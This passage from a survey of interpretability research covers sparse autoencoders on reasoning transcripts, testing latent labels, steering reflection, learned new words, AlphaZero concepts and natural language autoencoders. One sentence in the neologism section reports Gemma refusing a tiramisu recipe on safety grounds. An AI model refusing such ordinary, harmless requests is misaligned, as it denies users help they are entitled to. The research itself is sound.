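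Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, look for places where two models predict text differently. They describe each word by an embedding from a third model and the probabilities that the two models gave the word. They train an SAE with 3,000 latents on these descriptions and keep the latents whose words show a clear difference in probability. Among the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models, they found that larger models predicted archaic spelling better and that chat-tuned models predicted some kinds of dialogue better.

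The same method could be applied to reasoning transcripts to find the contexts in which a reasoning model behaves differently from its base model, without anyone having to define backtracking first. The method doesn't use either model's activations, so its latents aren't features of the models. It would only help researchers choose which passages to examine with a crosscoder.

### From examples to a label

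For each candidate, a careful procedure has four steps:

1. Collect passages on which the latent is strongly active, weakly active and inactive. The strongest examples alone may all come from one subject, which would make the label too narrow.
2. Have a language model propose a label based on these passages.
3. Have a language model apply the label to unseen passages, without the latent's values, and compare its marks with the latent's actual activity. This is called detection scoring.
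4. Steer with the latent or ablate it, and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

The labelling model should also be able to reject a latent. Tjuatja and Neubig first asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a latent's words formed a coherent group and, if so, what to call it. In a second round, the model could keep the label, replace it or reject the group. The researchers still had to rewrite some labels by hand and discard latents with no coherent meaning.

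Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that even a high detection score doesn't show whether a label describes what a latent does or something correlated with it.

Suppose a latent is active whenever a passage contains the word "wait", and a language model has labelled it "self-correction". The test uses 50 unseen passages on which the latent is active and 50 random ones on which it isn't. In reasoning text, "wait" usually introduces a correction, so 46 of the active passages contain one. Two of the inactive passages also contain a correction, but with different wording, such as "Actually, that's wrong". If the language model correctly marks which passages contain a correction, its marks agree with the latent on 46 + 48 = 94 of the 100 passages.

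We can then add 50 passages that contain "wait" but no correction, such as "Wait for the water to boil", and 50 that contain a correction but not the word "wait". The latent is active on every passage with the word and on none of the others, so the label is wrong about all 100 added passages.

| Test passages | Accuracy of "self-correction" | Accuracy of "the word 'wait'" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary passages | 94% | 100% |
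| 100 cue-matched passages | 0% | 100% |
| All 200 | 47% | 100% |

The added passages would also reveal a latent that is active only when "wait" introduces a correction. Such a latent would be inactive on all 100 passages, so each label would be right about half of them. Ma and colleagues' token injections and paraphrases supply passages of both kinds.

Testing a label on equal numbers of active and inactive passages also makes it look better than it is. In the example, "self-correction" fits 2 of the 50 inactive passages, or 4%. If the latent is active on 1 passage in 1,000, about 98% of the passages in a large collection that fit the label would not activate the latent.

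Intervening on a feature is a stronger test of its label. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong label would be unlikely to predict such a specific result. To test a supposed self-correction latent, researchers could amplify it while preventing the model from writing "wait". If the model still corrected more of its errors, that would support the label. If the effect disappeared, the latent might only promote the word.

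### A search for reasoning behaviors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, looked for reasoning behaviors in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They split its solutions to 500 mathematics problems into steps at line breaks and represented each step by the activation at the break. On these activations they trained an SAE with 2,048 latents, far more than the 5 to 50 that Venhoff and colleagues used for their sentence categories.

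GPT-5 classified each step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking or other. The researchers took the latents most active on reflection, removed those that were also strongly active on other behaviors, and averaged the remaining directions into a vector $w$. During new solutions, they changed the activation at the end of each step to

$$h' = h + \alpha\, w\,(w^\top h)$$

so that $\alpha = -1$ removes the component along $w$ and $\alpha = 1$ doubles it. On AIME 2025, the amount of reflection changed steadily with $\alpha$.

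| $\alpha$ | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The vector came from mathematics but also worked on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, amplifying it raised the number of reflection steps from 53 to 63, and removing it lowered the number to 45.

However, the vector comes from the model's last layer, where the activation mainly determines the next token. At the end of a step, that token is the first word of the next step, so the vector may control little more than whether the next step begins with "Wait". Zhang and colleagues also found that the latents for reflection and backtracking were only modestly separated, so the two names may not match a distinction in the model.

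To look for something new, they started from an objective instead of a definition. They gave each latent a score in a vector $S$ and adjusted the scores to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H\big(p(h + W_{\text{dec}}\,S)\big)\big]$$

where $p$ is the model's next-token prediction and $H$ is its entropy, which is low when the model puts most of the probability on one token. They called the highest-scoring latents confidence vectors. Intervening with these reduced reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell by one problem out of 30. Steps began less often with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and more often with numbers.

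The name "confidence" is questionable. On two other sets of questions, amplifying the component along this direction increased reflection, and removing it reduced reflection. We would expect the opposite from a direction for confidence. This may be because the formula scales whatever component is already present. If the component is usually negative, amplifying it pushes the activation further from confidence.

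All three behaviors also have everyday names. The researchers defined reflection and backtracking in advance and chose entropy because earlier work had linked it to reasoning. The study is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of search is feasible than that reasoning models have behaviors nobody had described.

### Coining words for unfamiliar concepts

A latent that is hard to describe may be a compound of familiar concepts, like the "Einstein" latent. The theory of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg predicts that a large enough dictionary will also contain the parts. If such a dictionary lacks them, the latent may represent something people have no word for.

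Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should coin new words, or neologisms, for such cases. An existing word encourages people to assume the model's concept is the same as theirs. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A separate name such as "sentiment-M" would be a reminder that the model's version may differ from the human one. Hewitt et al. accept that a long description might always be possible, but say a short word is easier to reuse and combine with others.

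One method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the vector the model receives as input for that word. Each training example has a request containing the new word, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

They used this to explore which answers Gemma, a Google model, rates highly. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and they trained the new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When a prompt used the new word in place of "good" to ask for an extremely good answer, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average. When the prompt asked for an extremely "not good" answer, the average was 3.2. In one published response to a "not good" prompt, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. Refusals were often among Gemma's lowest-rated answers,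 so the word helped to reveal part of the standard behind its ratings.

### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words in Gemma-3-4B for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and one-sentence answers. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, and Gemini, a stronger model, condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions into a single instruction. To check the instruction, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it produced the same behavior, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

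The table shows how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each prompt closed.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A model can thus learn a word without being able to explain it well, as with the frequent use of "like". It can also give an explanation that works but makes no sense to people. For the one-sentence concept, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

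Some of the synonyms may have come from the embedding each word started with in training. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Training each word from several starting points would show which descriptions are stable.

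Another experiment used a concept with no everyday name: answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. When the prompt used a new word for this concept, 67% of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But 63% of the answers with the new word were also short, so the word may partly mean "brief". When the prompt also asked for more numbers, only 4% of the answers were short, and only 24% qualified.

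In a reasoning model, researchers could train a word on passages that activate an unnamed latent, with similar passages that don't activate it as the rejected examples. They would then need to check that using the word activates the latent, because the word might capture some other difference between the passages. They could also train the same word in the base model. If it worked equally well there, the concept would probably not be new to the reasoning model.

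### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a concept from examples, without a name. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. When choosing a move, it searches through many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with inferior ones from the same search, and looked for a sparse direction $v$ that separated them:

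$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every move } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are AlphaZero's activations in the preferred and inferior continuations. As written, $v = 0$ would satisfy every condition, so the actual calculation presumably requires a minimum difference. To favour advanced concepts, the study used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero with slightly different playing strengths chose different moves.

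They then applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if it could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving that concept. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested for novelty by trying to rebuild each direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of main directions in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

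Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each received puzzles for three or four concepts. They solved one set, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. But there was no comparison group, and seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions might have encouraged the players to consider stranger moves. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero used training on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control, and this helped much less than training on a concept's own examples.

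Schut and colleagues gave the players no names for the concepts. They describe one as roughly a plan for moving pieces across the whole board, but warn that such descriptions oversimplify. They tested the players' understanding with new puzzles, so the test didn't depend on a description.

A similar test for a reasoning model would show people passages that activate an unnamed latent, then ask them to predict its activity on new passages, including cue-matched ones. If they succeeded, they would have learned what activates the latent, even if they couldn't put it into words. It would be harder to test whether they could use what they learned to improve their own reasoning, because a reasoning step rarely has a single best continuation, whereas each puzzle's solution was AlphaZero's move.

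Researchers could also adapt the novelty filter by replacing human games with the base model's activations on the same transcripts. A language model's activations probably vary at least slightly in every dimension, so the comparison would have to use only the main directions, as the chess study did.

### Describing activations in sentences

Some newer methods skip the dictionary and turn activations directly into text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. The answers are hard to check. As *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. If the activation comes from just after "Wait, that's wrong", the text alone is enough to suggest self-correction. A useful control is to give another model only the text and see whether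 the oracle does better than that model.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced another approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE, but its code is a short English text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, describes an activation $h$. Another, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover $h$. Training minimises

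$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Both begin by learning from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. At that stage, the unexplained variance is typically 0.6–0.7, and further training lowers it to 0.2–0.4.

The researchers tested a description by editing it. After Claude Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

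This is good evidence that the edited words affect the output. But as Šekrst and Geld argue, successful reconstruction doesn't make a description true, because a false sentence can contain enough information to identify the activation. "Lack" shows how a word can have a meaning for models that it doesn't have for people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit this risk with a penalty that keeps the descriptions close to their original style. They also report that descriptions often contain false details, although the general theme is usually right.

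*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on questions with known answers. Qwen had to identify a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions than when given the original text. The descriptions therefore revealed information that the model had but could not easily report.

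In another of their tests, which is closer to reasoning, Qwen had to answer mathematics problems without writing any working, and a judge checked whether the NLA's description mentioned a plausible technique. The score rose early in training, then fell even though reconstruction kept improving, possibly because other information was more useful for rebuilding the activation. The NLA with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore reveal less about the model's reasoning than one from earlier in training.

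Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised those it could show to be false. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can check facts about the text but not claims about an unfamiliar internal concept.

### The limits of existing vocabulary

All these methods are partly circular when the concept is new. A language model that labels a latent is limited to words it has already learned, and may label it with the nearest familiar concept. If the same model then scores the label, it may repeat the mistake. Using a different model helps, but Gemma and Gemini both gave shorter answers when asked for a "lack" answer, so even separate models can share an interpretation that people don't have.

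*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores candidate phrases against an activation and checks whether the ranking changes when the activation is replaced with another. This guards against a ranking that doesn't depend on the activation, but the top phrase may still fit poorly if no candidate is right.

An NLA can combine words freely, but it has a similar problem when researchers reuse it on a changed model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs work on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model with little loss in reconstruction, but distillation on long reasoning may be a much larger change. Researchers could apply an NLA trained on the base model to both the base and reasoning models, using the same transcripts, and look for new concepts at steps where reconstruction error rises sharply only in the reasoning model. The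 NLA's descriptions would be least trustworthy at those steps, so researchers would have to work out the concepts from examples and interventions.
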